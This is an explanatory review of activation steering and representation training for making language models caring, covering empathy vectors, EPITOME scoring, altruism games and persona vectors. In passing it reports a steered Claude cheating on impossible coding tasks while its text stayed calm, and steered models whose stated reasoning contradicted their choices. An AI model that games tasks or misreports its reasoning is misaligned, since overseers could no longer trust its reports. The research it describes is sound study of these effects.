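# Activation Steering and Representation Training for Giving AI Systems a Caring Disposition

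## What steering and representation training are, and what care means here

Activation steering and representation training change how a large language model behaves by changing the numbers inside it. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in these numbers correlate with traits of the writing, such as honesty, flattery or warmth. Steering adds such a pattern to the activations while the model writes. Representation training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers it uses to compute activations, until the model produces the pattern without steering.

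Several groups have applied these techniques to empathy, generosity and emotional support. Nearly all of them used open models, whose weights anyone can download, with fewer than 10 billion weights (parameters). The largest commercial systems are much bigger, and results from small models may not carry over to them. The main exception is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), in which the company studied its own Claude Sonnet 4.5.

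### From text to activations

The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this work, each list has 4,096 numbers. The lists then pass through 32 layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Each part adds its result to the token's list, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

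A twenty-token message therefore produces 640 lists of 4,096 numbers, one for each token at each of the 32 layers, or about 2.6 million numbers before the first word of the reply. "An activation" means one of those lists.

Steering is possible because every layer adds to the residual stream. An experimenter can add to it too, and the later layers will process the addition as though an earlier layer had put it there.

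### Why a trait might be a direction

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the step from one point to another has a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode high-level concepts as such directions. The classic evidence comes from Word2vec, a 2013 system that assigned each word one list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave a list close to the one for "queen".

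Encoding something like anger helps a model predict human text because, as Anthropic points out, an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. It is much less clear why the encoding should be a straight line. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) separates a weak form of the hypothesis that features are linear (some are) from a strong form (all are), and finds much better support for the weak one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows precisely why steering works. Models also appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition, so the features' directions overlap and steering along one can affect others.

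Directions are also easy to find. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a trait off activations, can often separate kind text from cold text almost perfectly. This proves less than it seems to, because ordinary vocabulary reveals a lot about a text's emotion even when the emotion isn't named. Anthropic extracted its emotion directions from stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a similar exercise that used averages of fixed word vectors instead of language-model activations. Those averages picked the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51% of the time, against 8.3% for a uniform guess.

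Anthropic also has stronger evidence than the stories. Its researchers varied only the dose of Tylenol that a user claimed in a prompt to have taken. As the dose became life-threatening, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell, which vocabulary can hardly explain. They also added emotion directions to the model's activations and saw its choices change. This is evidence that the directions affect behavior, which a probe alone can't establish.

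Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call these two activities reading and control, and warn that success at reading does not guarantee success at control. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, found that empathy directions in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were easy to detect, but steering with them was at best partly effective.

### The steering equation

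Almost every steering experiment uses some version of one line:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the activation the model computes at a chosen layer for the current token. The steering vector *v* has the same number of entries as *h* and points from "without the trait" towards "with the trait". Researchers usually get it by averaging activations over examples that show the trait and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. The steering strength α is a number that sets how far to move *h* along *v*. A positive α strengthens the trait, a negative one weakens it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The remaining layers receive the result, *h'*, in place of *h*.

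Suppose the vectors had three numbers instead of 4,096. If *h* is (0.5, −1, 2), *v* is (0.2, 0, −0.4) and α is 2, then *h'* is (0.9, −1, 1.2). The experimenter's code repeats this calculation as the model generates each new token. The weights never change, so the intervention ends when the code stops.

Papers differ in where they add the vector. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, add it at the newest token, mostly at layer 15. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) describes adding an emotional-support vector at the last 15 token positions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, give each intermediate layer its own vector.

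They also measure α in different units, so its values can't be compared directly across studies. Ha and colleagues multiply the raw difference between averages by α and go no higher than 2. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, first scales the vector to length one and then uses values up to 20. Jisun measures α in standard deviations of the activations along the direction, and goes up to 8 in the main experiments and 24 in a follow-up check on one model.

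Steering degrades the text past a certain strength because it pushes the activations outside the range that the later layers were trained to handle. At high strengths, the steered model in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) wrote grandiose prose and occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

### Four ways to change behaviour

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A curt reply tells them to practise and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges that it sounds stressful before suggesting a quick run-through. There are four ways to get a model to give the second reply instead of the first.

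The easiest method is an instruction in the prompt, which can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that it was either a "selfish" or a "generous" decision maker and left every other word the same. On average, the "selfish" model gave a stranger 22.1% of a sum of money, and the "generous" one gave 49.1%. But an instruction adds to the text the model has to process, and its strength can be adjusted only roughly, by changing the wording from "warm" to "very warm", for example.

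Steering lets users adjust the strength of the effect. It needs no training and very few examples; the earliest version of the method used just two prompts. But it requires access to the model's activations, so people who can reach a model only through a company's standard interface can't use it.

Training on activations, or representation training, makes the change permanent. Zou and colleagues' version, LoRRA, uses a frozen copy of the model to compute a target, which is the activation for an ordinary prompt plus a multiple of the difference between activations under two opposed prompts. It then trains small additional weight matrices until the model's activation, given only the ordinary prompt, is close to the target. Those matrices can be merged into the model afterwards, so the trait needs no extra computation when the model runs.

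Companies mostly train models on text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) use both methods, as well as prompting, to induce warmth. Character training, which makes a described personality the model's default, is also a form of training on text.

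The last two methods both alter weights, but they differ in what the loss (the error that training reduces) measures. A loss on text measures only the words, whatever internal computation produces them, while a loss on activations constrains part of that computation and affects the words indirectly. Training on activations appeals to anyone who wants a caring disposition rather than caring phrases, because a trait held in the representations might show up in situations the training examples never covered, though it might not. Lambert reports that fine-tuning on personality data holds up better than prompting and outperforms steering, so anyone who proposes steering as a way to build products needs to justify that choice. Steering is more clearly useful as an experiment, because it can show that a particular internal pattern changes behaviour, which neither a prompt nor a fine-tuned model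 shows directly.

### A short history

By 2016, researchers were shifting image generators along a "smile" direction. Some early work on text models, in 2020 and 2022, used a separate classifier or a new optimisation for every vector. In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues introduced a simpler method called activation addition. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the model's activations on a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, made GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) write about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering.

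The expanded version of the paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, reports more modest results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the love-minus-hate vector cut a toxicity score by 20% on one set of prompts, compared with 29% for the best rival method. On a second set, the improvement was 6%, and disfluency rose from 19.3 to 48.0. The method had looked state of the art in the first results, but stronger methods later overtook it.

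*Representation Engineering* followed in October 2023. It extended this work to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and harmlessness, introduced LoRRA, and reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models were far weaker than current ones, so the lasting contribution is the method rather than the results.

In 2024, Nina Rimsky (also published as Panickssery) and colleagues formalised contrastive activation addition, which replaces the single pair of words with averages over many examples. Most of the empathy studies still follow this method. Representation rerouting, a defence against misuse, was also introduced that year. It trains the weights so that the activations behind unwanted outputs move away from their original positions.

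In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method for finding persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. The method starts from a written description of a trait. A second language model uses the description to write instructions that encourage or suppress the trait. The target model then answers under both kinds of instruction, and the vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases. Their examples were evil, sycophancy (flattery and agreement at the expense of accuracy) and hallucination, all traits a developer would want to reduce.

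Work on care began in earnest at the end of that year with Cadile's study of empathy, and the papers on altruism and supportive replies followed in 2026. Doubts about the method have grown over the same period. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is a thesis on when the vectors fail.

### Three things called care

These papers use "empathy", "altruism" and "care" for at least three different things, and a result about one is often not evidence about the others.

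One aspect of care is recognising another's state, which psychologists call cognitive empathy. The Tylenol experiment is a nearly pure example, because something inside the model tracks danger to the user before the reply begins.

Another is expressing concern. Several of the studies measure it with EPITOME, which scores supportive replies from 0 to 2 on each of emotional reaction (whether the reply responds with feeling), interpretation (whether it conveys an understanding of the situation) and exploration (whether it asks questions). Interpretation overlaps with recognition, but EPITOME scores only the understanding expressed in the reply.

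The third is giving something up to help someone. Cadile defines "empathy-in-action" as a willingness to set aside a requested goal to meet a need, even when doing so derails the task. Economists' games offer a cleaner measure. In the Dictator Game, a player receives, say, 100 units and decides how much to give an anonymous stranger who can do nothing in return. People give about 28% on average. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave 46.4% with no persona in its prompt. But the model has no money to lose, so the game records only which number it produces when the prompt describes a sacrifice.

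A con artist can show the first two kinds of care without the third, and what a model says can similarly be a poor guide to what it does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, steering towards altruism raised average giving from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, but at high steering strengths the model's stated reasoning sometimes disagreed with its final choice. Anthropic found a sharper mismatch when it added the "desperate" direction to Claude, which made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its text stayed calm and methodical.

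None of the three is a disposition yet, because a disposition has to persist across situations. Anthropic describes its emotion directions as mostly local. They represent whatever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, including a story character's, and do not track the model's own state over time. For example, the "loving" direction is active when a user says that everything is terrible, but that is a single episode. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes this distinction between emotion and character in its title.

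None of these experiments tests whether a model feels anything, and they could not settle the question, because steering experiments measure only outputs. Anthropic says this about its own results, and Jisun limits every claim to empathy expressed in text. Zhang and colleagues add that their labels for the model's internal features do not establish human-like processes behind them. Anthropic uses the weaker term "functional emotions" for representations that influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, disputes even this term, objecting that Claude's representations alter its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotion does in animals. This objection also concerns what the representations do, not whether the model has any experience.

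## The definition, examples and judge that the methods need

Researchers must decide what care looks like before they can find a model's caring direction. They do this by labelling some replies as caring, writing two opposed prompts, describing the trait in a paragraph or drawing up a short list of principles. That material then defines "care" for the rest of the process. Software automates most of the remaining steps, so the choice of material deserves at least as much scrutiny as the calculations that follow.

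### Scoring one reply with EPITOME

EPITOME is the most detailed definition in these studies. Ashish Sharma and three colleagues published it in 2020 for the support that strangers give each other on mental-health forums. It has three scales, each scored from 0 to 2. Human annotators used them to label Reddit replies, and classifiers trained on those labels can score new replies.

Suppose someone posts that they have failed a nursing exam for the second time and can't face telling their parents. A stranger replies, "Everything will work out. You must be dreading that phone call more than the resit. Do you want to talk about it?" Under the annotation guidelines that Ha and colleagues reproduce, the reply gets 1 for emotional reaction because "Everything will work out" implies concern without stating a feeling. "I'm so sad to hear this" would get 2. The reply gets 2 for interpretation because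 it guesses what the writer feels, whereas a bare "I understand" would get 1. It gets 1 for exploration because its question is generic. "What did they say last time?" would get 2 because it is about this person's situation.

The guidelines give the guess a 2 even if it is wrong. The writer may, for example, be far more worried about paying for another year of study than about the phone call. Practical help earns no points, but a reply can also score 2 for interpretation by describing a similar experience of the replier's own. Although this is reasonable when the replier is a human volunteer, it is odd to credit a language model for describing an experience it has not had.

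For each component, Ha and colleagues took 100 replies with a label of 1 or 2 and 100 with a label of 0, so the invented reply above would count as a "high" example of all three. They left out posts shorter than 100 characters because these often give too little context. They also left out posts with words related to suicide or self-harm, because models are more likely to answer those with a refusal or a stock safety message. Both exclusions make sense, but the second means that the vectors are based on few posts from the writers in the greatest danger.

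### What six groups supplied

Other researchers start from very different material, and two groups train the model on text instead of computing a steering vector. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to take on eleven personalities. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training a model on documents about compassion towards sentient beings, after its initial training on general text and before it learns to follow instructions.

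| Study | What the researchers supplied | What counts as care | What they contrasted it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | 100 high and 100 low EPITOME replies for each component | Expressing concern, showing understanding or asking questions | Replies that scored 0 |
| Cadile | 50 pairs of texts written by other language models | Putting a person's need before the task | Pursuing the task efficiently |
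| Zhang and colleagues | Two prompts that differ in one word | Being "generous" with $100 | Being "selfish" with it |
| Runjin Chen and colleagues | A written description of a trait | Whatever the description says | Answers under instructions to suppress the trait |
| Maiya and colleagues | About ten first-person statements and a teacher model | Whatever the statements say | The model's ordinary answers |
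| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | 2,500 generated documents, 300 of them kept back for testing | Weighing animals' welfare as part of competent work | Nothing |

A steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on caring and uncaring examples, so the choice of uncaring examples matters as much as that of caring ones. Cadile's non-empathic texts came from a prompt for a "task-focused" assistant that treats "all elements of the scenario as variables to be optimized". Such an assistant is single-minded but not necessarily cruel or greedy. Zhang and colleagues instead contrast giving money with keeping it. A surgeon who ignores a colleague's tears to finish an operation would be at the uncaring end of Cadile's scale but could be anywhere on Zhang and colleagues' scale.

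Two of the personalities that Maiya and colleagues developed could be described as "caring". The "loving" one validates people's feelings and offers kind, hopeful support. The "flourishing" one tells hard truths and puts the flourishing of humanity above everything else. The difference would probably matter to someone about to put their savings into a failing restaurant. Each personality starts as a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements, which the team calls a constitution. The team revised the details after testing early models.

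The team wrote several user messages for each of those ten statements, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model added more. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered the messages in character to give the small model examples to learn from. Because this large body of text is based on the ten statements, a poorly chosen adjective in the constitution could affect all of it.

The animal-welfare documents presented welfare as a practical factor that sophisticated institutions take into account, so that the model would learn compassion as part of doing a job well. They contained no instruction to care about animals. Appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective at increasing compassion, but this may mean that the model learned to go along with respected institutions, in which case its concern for animals depends on the views it attributes to them.

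### The search and the judge

Even with a copy of the weights, researchers have to find out where to add the vector and how strongly. Ha and colleagues tried every fourth layer from 3 to 31 (up to 27 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has fewer layers), at strengths of −1, 1 and 2, for three components and three models. With 200 posts per setting, that comes to 41,400 steered replies. The search was useful because the effect depended on the layer. Using the same examples and a strength of 1, they raised Mistral-7B's average for emotional reaction from 1.03 to 1.15 at layer 15 and cut it to 0.01 at layer 31.

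Reading 41,400 replies by hand is impractical, so the search needs an automated judge, and the choice of setting depends on what that judge scores highly. Ha and colleagues used the EPITOME classifiers, then checked the layer-15 results with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model given the same guidelines and told not to reward length by itself. No human rated the steered replies. The two judges scored Llama's unsteered replies very differently, with an average interpretation score of 0.46 from the classifier and 1.88 from GPT-5-mini.

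Other studies judged their models differently. *Persona Vectors in Games* used GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of altruism and the amount of money the steered model gave away, which can be measured without a judge. Cadile assessed whether steered text was coherent by counting keywords and looking for repetition. Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air to identify which trait a reply expressed, but the same model had written the replies their models were trained on. If GLM 4.5 Air portrays warmth oddly, its own judgments are unlikely to reveal the problem.

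Ha and colleagues picked layer 15 as the best layer using the same replies that supply their main results, which tends to exaggerate the layer's effect. The exaggeration is probably small here, because a strength of 1 at layer 15 raised the intended score for every combination of model and component, and repeat runs on Llama with newly drawn examples gave effects in the same direction.

### What else differs between caring and uncaring examples

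Subtracting one average from another removes what the two sets of examples share and keeps every difference between them. If the caring replies are also longer, the vector points partly towards length, and if they use warmer words, partly towards those words, whether or not the reply helps the reader.

Cadile tested whether a probe for empathy relied on warm vocabulary. In Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the probe had perfectly separated 15 empathic texts from their 15 non-empathic counterparts. Cadile then replaced 41 words such as "empathy" and "compassion", with 13 or 14 replacements per pair, and the separation was still perfect. The gap between the two groups' average scores narrowed only from 5.2 to 4.7. So the probe doesn't rely on those words, but it may rely on others, because a list of empathy words would leave "efficiency", "objective" and "optimise" in the non-empathic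 texts.

A control that Cadile ran for another purpose gives more reason to worry. Cadile tested a hundred random directions as probes and measured their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen empathic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-empathic one. The mean was 0.50, which is chance. But the standard deviation was 0.24, whereas sampling error in sets this small would give about 0.11, and one direction in twenty scored above 0.857. Since random directions can so often tell the two sets of texts apart, the sets probably differ in a great many ways, or in one very large way.

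Cadile suspects that the probe measures the "absence of task focus" more than the presence of empathy, because all the replies in a further test scored below zero, with the empathic ones less far below. This evidence is weak, because all of a model's activations can share an offset that pushes every score below zero, whatever the direction means. A better reason for the suspicion is that the non-empathic texts came from a prompt about efficiency, so the direction must point partly away from task focus.

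The EPITOME vectors also have two problems. First, Ha and colleagues did not pair their high and low replies by post, so if sadder posts attract warmer replies, the emotional-reaction vector contains some of the posts' sadness as well as the replies' warmth. Second, replies that ask questions probably contain little interpretation when they are only a sentence or two long. If so, an exploration vector built from them would lower interpretation as it raised exploration, because of which replies were used.

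Ha and colleagues checked for this on Llama by rebuilding the vectors from high and low sets with exactly the same mix of scores on the other two components. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposites. The cosine between the exploration and interpretation vectors moved from −0.41 to −0.14 after this matching. Steering towards exploration lowered emotional reaction by 0.12 points with the original vectors and by 0.05 with the matched ones. The matched vectors still raised the scores they were meant to raise. Much of the apparent conflict between the parts of empathy therefore came from the selection of replies, at least in the one model and single sample they checked.

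Higher exploration scores don't always come with longer replies. Ha and colleagues also tried simply instructing Qwen to reflect the writer's situation, show understanding and ask one follow-up question. Its exploration score rose from 0.04 to 1.70, while its replies shrank from about 127 tokens to 69. Its interpretation score fell slightly, even though the instruction included showing understanding. The researchers made only a light check for the effects of length and question marks, so they treat steering towards exploration as control over what the classifier scores and do not claim that the model explores more deeply.

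Zhang and colleagues' one-word contrast avoids most of these problems because the answer has to be just an integer, with no room for warm phrasing or extra length. But "generous" is praise and "selfish" is blame, so a vector built from the two words could include approval and disapproval as well as a tendency to give.

### Noisy examples, and where to read the activations

Some unwanted differences are random, and a few hundred examples are too few to average them away completely. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to filter them out with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list had 131,072 entries. The researchers kept the features whose averages differed most between positive and negative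 examples and set the others to zero. They converted the result back into ordinary activations and computed the steering vector from those.

They tested six traits on Llama, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), with 50 prompts for each. They measured success as the increase in the share of answers that showed the trait. For vectors made by subtracting averages, filtering improved success on every trait except refusal, which fell from 34% to 32%. Sycophancy rose from 16% to 26%. These figures are the best of four filter settings, and a single prompt accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller gains mean little. Success also generally fell when the team added the discarded features back in increasing amounts, which is more convincing evidence for filtering.

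None of the six traits is care. The filter also wouldn't remove the confounds described above, because it keeps the features that differ most between the two sets. For example, if the caring replies are consistently longer, it would keep length.

Where in the text researchers record activations also matters. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that ask for a behaviour, answers that display it, and the two together. They recorded activations at the final token or averaged them over all tokens, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The target behaviours included mentioning cats or coffee, sounding happy or flattering, refusing requests and writing readable nonsense.

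Steering vectors taken from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, had an average success rate of 48% across three models. Vectors taken from the answers alone had a rate of about 20%, even though the answers were full of the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering vectors are best taken from the point where the model is about to act, and that later activations mostly reflect what it has already done.

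If that holds for empathy, Ha and colleagues read their activations in a poor place, the last token of a finished reply. The closest setup in Ye and colleagues' comparison, which read the final token of the prompt and answer together, succeeded only 25% of the time. The EPITOME vectors do work, but reading the activations just before the reply starts might produce stronger ones. This is uncertain because Ye and colleagues' targets did not include care, and they acknowledge that the original persona-vector study, which covered a few character traits, reached a different conclusion. Their own results also vary. On Qwen, averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than reading the end of the prompt, at 53% against 51%.

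Reading the activations before the reply would also change where the definition of care comes from. Human annotators decide which finished replies are caring. If the vector instead comes from a prompt that says "answer with compassion", with no reply, it captures whatever the model was about to write. The definition comes from the model's earlier training, and nobody has inspected it.

### Who is inside the circle of care

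EPITOME covers only a writer and the person replying. If the writer is furious with a sister, a reply that paraphrases the fury scores 2 for interpretation, even if it is very unfair to the sister. Most of the other definitions also cover concern for only one person. The Dictator Game involves a single anonymous stranger, and in one of Cadile's scenarios the model chooses between collecting coins and helping someone who is being harassed. Nothing about a vector built from Reddit replies suggests that it would produce concern for people outside the conversation or for animals.

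Some of the training on text aims at care for a wider range of beings. Maiya and colleagues' "loving" personality has a deep love for all living beings, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* aims at compassion for sentient beings. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) go furthest in trying to define the idea precisely, in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. They draw on Buddhist ethics to propose "boundless care", which is unconditional and extends to the flourishing of all beings without favouritism. They mean an orientation towards reducing suffering, which need not come with any particular feeling. They also warn against "dumb compassion", the urge to help without understanding what causes the distress. A reply that scores 2 for emotional reaction and 0 for interpretation would be a fair example.

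Their formula comes from active inference, a theory in neuroscience. On this theory, a brain or machine keeps a model of the world and adjusts its beliefs and actions to reduce its "free energy", which measures roughly how badly the model fits what it observes. With its logarithm split into separate terms, their formula for boundless care is:

$$F_{\text{care}} = \mathrm{E}_q\big[\ln q(s,w,u) - \ln p(u) - \ln p(s,w\mid u) - \ln p(o\mid s,w,\gamma_w)\big]$$

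Here *o* is what the system observes, *s* its own state, *w* the well-being of others and *u* the courses of action open to it. The function *q* is the system's current estimate of *s*, *w* and *u* together, and E_q is the average weighted by that estimate. The three terms in *p* are the system's model of the world: how likely each course of action is in the first place, how *s* and *w* depend on the course of action, and how likely the observations are given *s* and *w*. The average is small when the estimate fits both the model and the observations.

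The precision term, γ_w, is the confidence the system places in its evidence about others' well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues would set it high for signs of distress, which would make distress very hard for the system to ignore. If errors follow a bell curve, a gap of size *e* between the expected and the observed signal adds ½γ_w*e*² to the free energy, which also includes a term that doesn't depend on the gap. A gap of 2 adds 2 when γ_w is 1, and 20 when γ_w is 10.

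But a torturer also attends closely to distress. High precision alone would make the system track suffering accurately, and it could reduce its prediction error just by coming to expect suffering. To make it relieve suffering, its designers would have to build in an expectation that others will be well, because in active inference a goal is an expectation that the system acts to fulfil. That expectation would belong in *p*(*s*, *w* | *u*), but the formula doesn't specify it. Laukkonen and colleagues intend something like it, since they describe a system that treats others' suffering as its own error signal.

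"All beings" is also missing from the mathematics. A single symbol, *w*, stands for everyone's well-being, and no rule covers what to do when helping one being harms another. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some suffering serves a longer-term good, as in raising a child, but the formula gives no way to tell when it does.

They added contemplative instructions to prompts for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tested it on 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests. Another language model scored the answers. Most of the six kinds of instruction, one of them about boundless care, produced significantly safer answers than the unmodified prompts did. The experiment didn't test whether the model's concern extends to everyone affected by its answers. It also didn't test the formula, because they did not train a language model on it. An ordinary language model has no separate variable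 for others' well-being and no precision setting to turn up, so someone would have to design a substitute first.

One of Laukkonen and colleagues' suggestions for training is a constitution with a clause such as "Regard others' suffering as your own misalignment signal." Among the studies here, Maiya and colleagues' "loving" models come closest to this, though their constitution was written to shape a personality and doesn't use active inference.

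## Computing a direction for care, and whether there is only one

Researchers can compute a steering vector from caring and uncaring examples with little more than subtraction. The best evidence so far suggests that a model has several empathy vectors, and that they partly work against each other. Subtraction produces exactly one vector whatever is inside the model, so it is easy to talk about "the empathy vector" as though there were only one.

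### Difference of means

The standard method has three steps. Researchers run the model on every example and record the activation at one layer. They average the activations of the caring examples and, separately, those of the uncaring ones. Then they subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

Here *P* is the set of caring examples, *N* the set of uncaring ones and *h* the activation for one example.

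Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two caring replies give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two uncaring replies give (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The steering vector is (4, 2) − (2, 1) = (2, 1).

Suppose the first number tracks warmth and the second tracks the length of the reply. The caring replies were longer on average, so the vector is (2, 1), and adding it once raises warmth by 2 and length by 1. The vector is also misleading as a probe, which scores a new activation by multiplying its entries by the matching entries of the vector and adding the results. A short, warm reply at (4, 0) scores 8, while a long, cold one at (2, 5) scores 9.

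Matching the examples more closely solves this problem. If the uncaring replies had been (1, 3) and (3, 1), they would have matched the caring ones in average length, and the vector would have been (2, 0). *Persona Non Grata* (2026) does this for the Big Five, psychologists' standard dimensions of personality. For each trait, it uses 200 pairs of sentences that match in length, topic and grammatical structure.

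Many studies pair two replies to the same prompt so that whatever the replies share cancels, as *SYNC* (2026) explains. Pairing doesn't change the result of the calculation. The differences within the two original pairs are (2, −1) and (2, 3), which again average to (2, 1). Pairing helps only because it puts the same prompts on both sides of the comparison.

*SYNC* also describes training the vector instead of computing it by subtraction. The model's weights stay frozen, and an optimiser adjusts only the vector until adding it makes the preferred reply of each pair more likely relative to the other. This requires a training run for every trait. It also doesn't control for length, because a vector that favours longer replies would do well in training whenever the preferred replies are longer.

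### Principal components

Zou and colleagues use a different calculation for reading concepts, which they call linear artificial tomography by analogy with brain scanning. They put each text into a template question about how much of a concept the text contains, and record the activation at the template's last token. They then take differences between pairs of activations and find the first principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most, which they call the reading vector.

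This method needs no labels, so it avoids importing annotators' biases, and 5 to 128 texts are usually enough. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so other evidence has to show which direction means more of the concept. In one test of truthfulness, the team used 25 labelled examples to determine the direction and choose the layer.

The toy example shows how the method can go wrong. The two paired differences, (2, −1) and (2, 3), are equal in warmth and differ only in length, so they vary most along (0, 1), which is length alone. For behaviours such as honesty, where they know which half of each pair shows the behaviour, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference. That turns the pair into (−2, 1) and (2, 3), which vary most along (2, 1), the same direction that subtraction gave. With more than two pairs, the methods can give different directions, because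 the principal component is the direction of greatest variation, and length may vary more than warmth.

Zou and colleagues also found that any fixed steering vector is limited because it pushes every input in the same direction. They got significantly stronger control by running each new input under two opposed prompts and steering with the difference between the two activations. This requires extra computation on every input.

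### Taking out what isn't care

Zhao and colleagues used the features of a sparse autoencoder to filter noise out of their examples. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) builds steering vectors from such features directly. It ranks each feature by how much its average differs between examples with and without a trait, then uses the relevant ones. It targeted traits to suppress, which did not include empathy. The ranking relies on the same subtraction as before, so it could still select a feature for length. But if the autoencoder has a separate feature for length, a researcher can at least recognise and delete it.

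Anthropic used neutral text to remove confounds from its emotion vectors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged the activations from each story's fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The "loving" vector is the average for the loving stories minus the average across all the emotions. The researchers then ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that accounted for half of the variation in those activations, and removed them from every emotion vector.

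If neutral texts in the toy example differ mainly in length, their first principal component is (0, 1). Removing that component from (2, 1) leaves (2, 0), the same result as matching the examples. This method removes only confounds that also vary in neutral text, so it would miss any found only in love stories. Anthropic reports that this step reduced token-to-token noise but left its qualitative findings unchanged, and it expects some confounds to remain.

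The direction also depends on the comparison group. Anthropic's "loving" vector contrasts love with other emotions, including grief and rage, not with indifference. It makes words such as "treasure" and "loved" more likely and words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly" less likely. The vector therefore looks more like affection than a readiness to help.

### From a description to a vector

The persona-vector method of Runjin Chen and colleagues automates difference of means. Lambert sets out the steps, and later papers fill in the settings:

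1. A strong language model turns a description of the trait into pairs of opposed instructions. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used five pairs. Their writer model also produced forty questions, half of which they held back for testing, and a guide for scoring the trait from 0 to 100.
2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. *Persona Matters* (2026) keeps an answer only if GPT-4.1-mini gives it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.
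3. Researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then compute the difference of means at every layer.
4. They steer with the candidates and keep the layer that has the strongest effect. *Persona Matters* skips this search and uses a layer about halfway through the model for every trait.

The procedure also works with models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combines 20 prompts with five ways of inducing a persona and applies a similar quality filter. Such a filter gives a cleaner vector, but it also makes the definition of compassion depend on the judge model. If GPT-4.1-mini doesn't label a blunt reply as compassionate, that reply is left out of the average.

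The choice of model that writes the instructions has only a moderate effect. On a personality benchmark, Feng and colleagues' vectors scored 9.60 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the instructions and 8.93 when a Qwen model with about a billion parameters did. Prompting alone for the trait scored 8.39.

One of their ten traits is "compassionate", their name for the high end of agreeableness. Their description covers kindness and attention to others' needs, but also trust and a preference for harmony, which a caring person need not have. The judge already gave the unsteered model 90.8 out of 100 for compassion, which left the vector little room to raise the score. Strengths of 1 and 2 raised it to 95.9 and 97.1, while a strength of −1 lowered it to 71.8. The vector is therefore better evidence that researchers can reduce compassion than that they can increase it.

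The choice of layer also mattered little for compassion, which scored between 91.3 and 95.8 at all five layers the team tried in Qwen2.5-7B. Layer 20 had the highest average across the ten traits, at 71.4 compared with 56.9 for the next best layer, but a large part of that lead came from "careless", which scored 84.4 at layer 20 and at most 17.5 at the other four.

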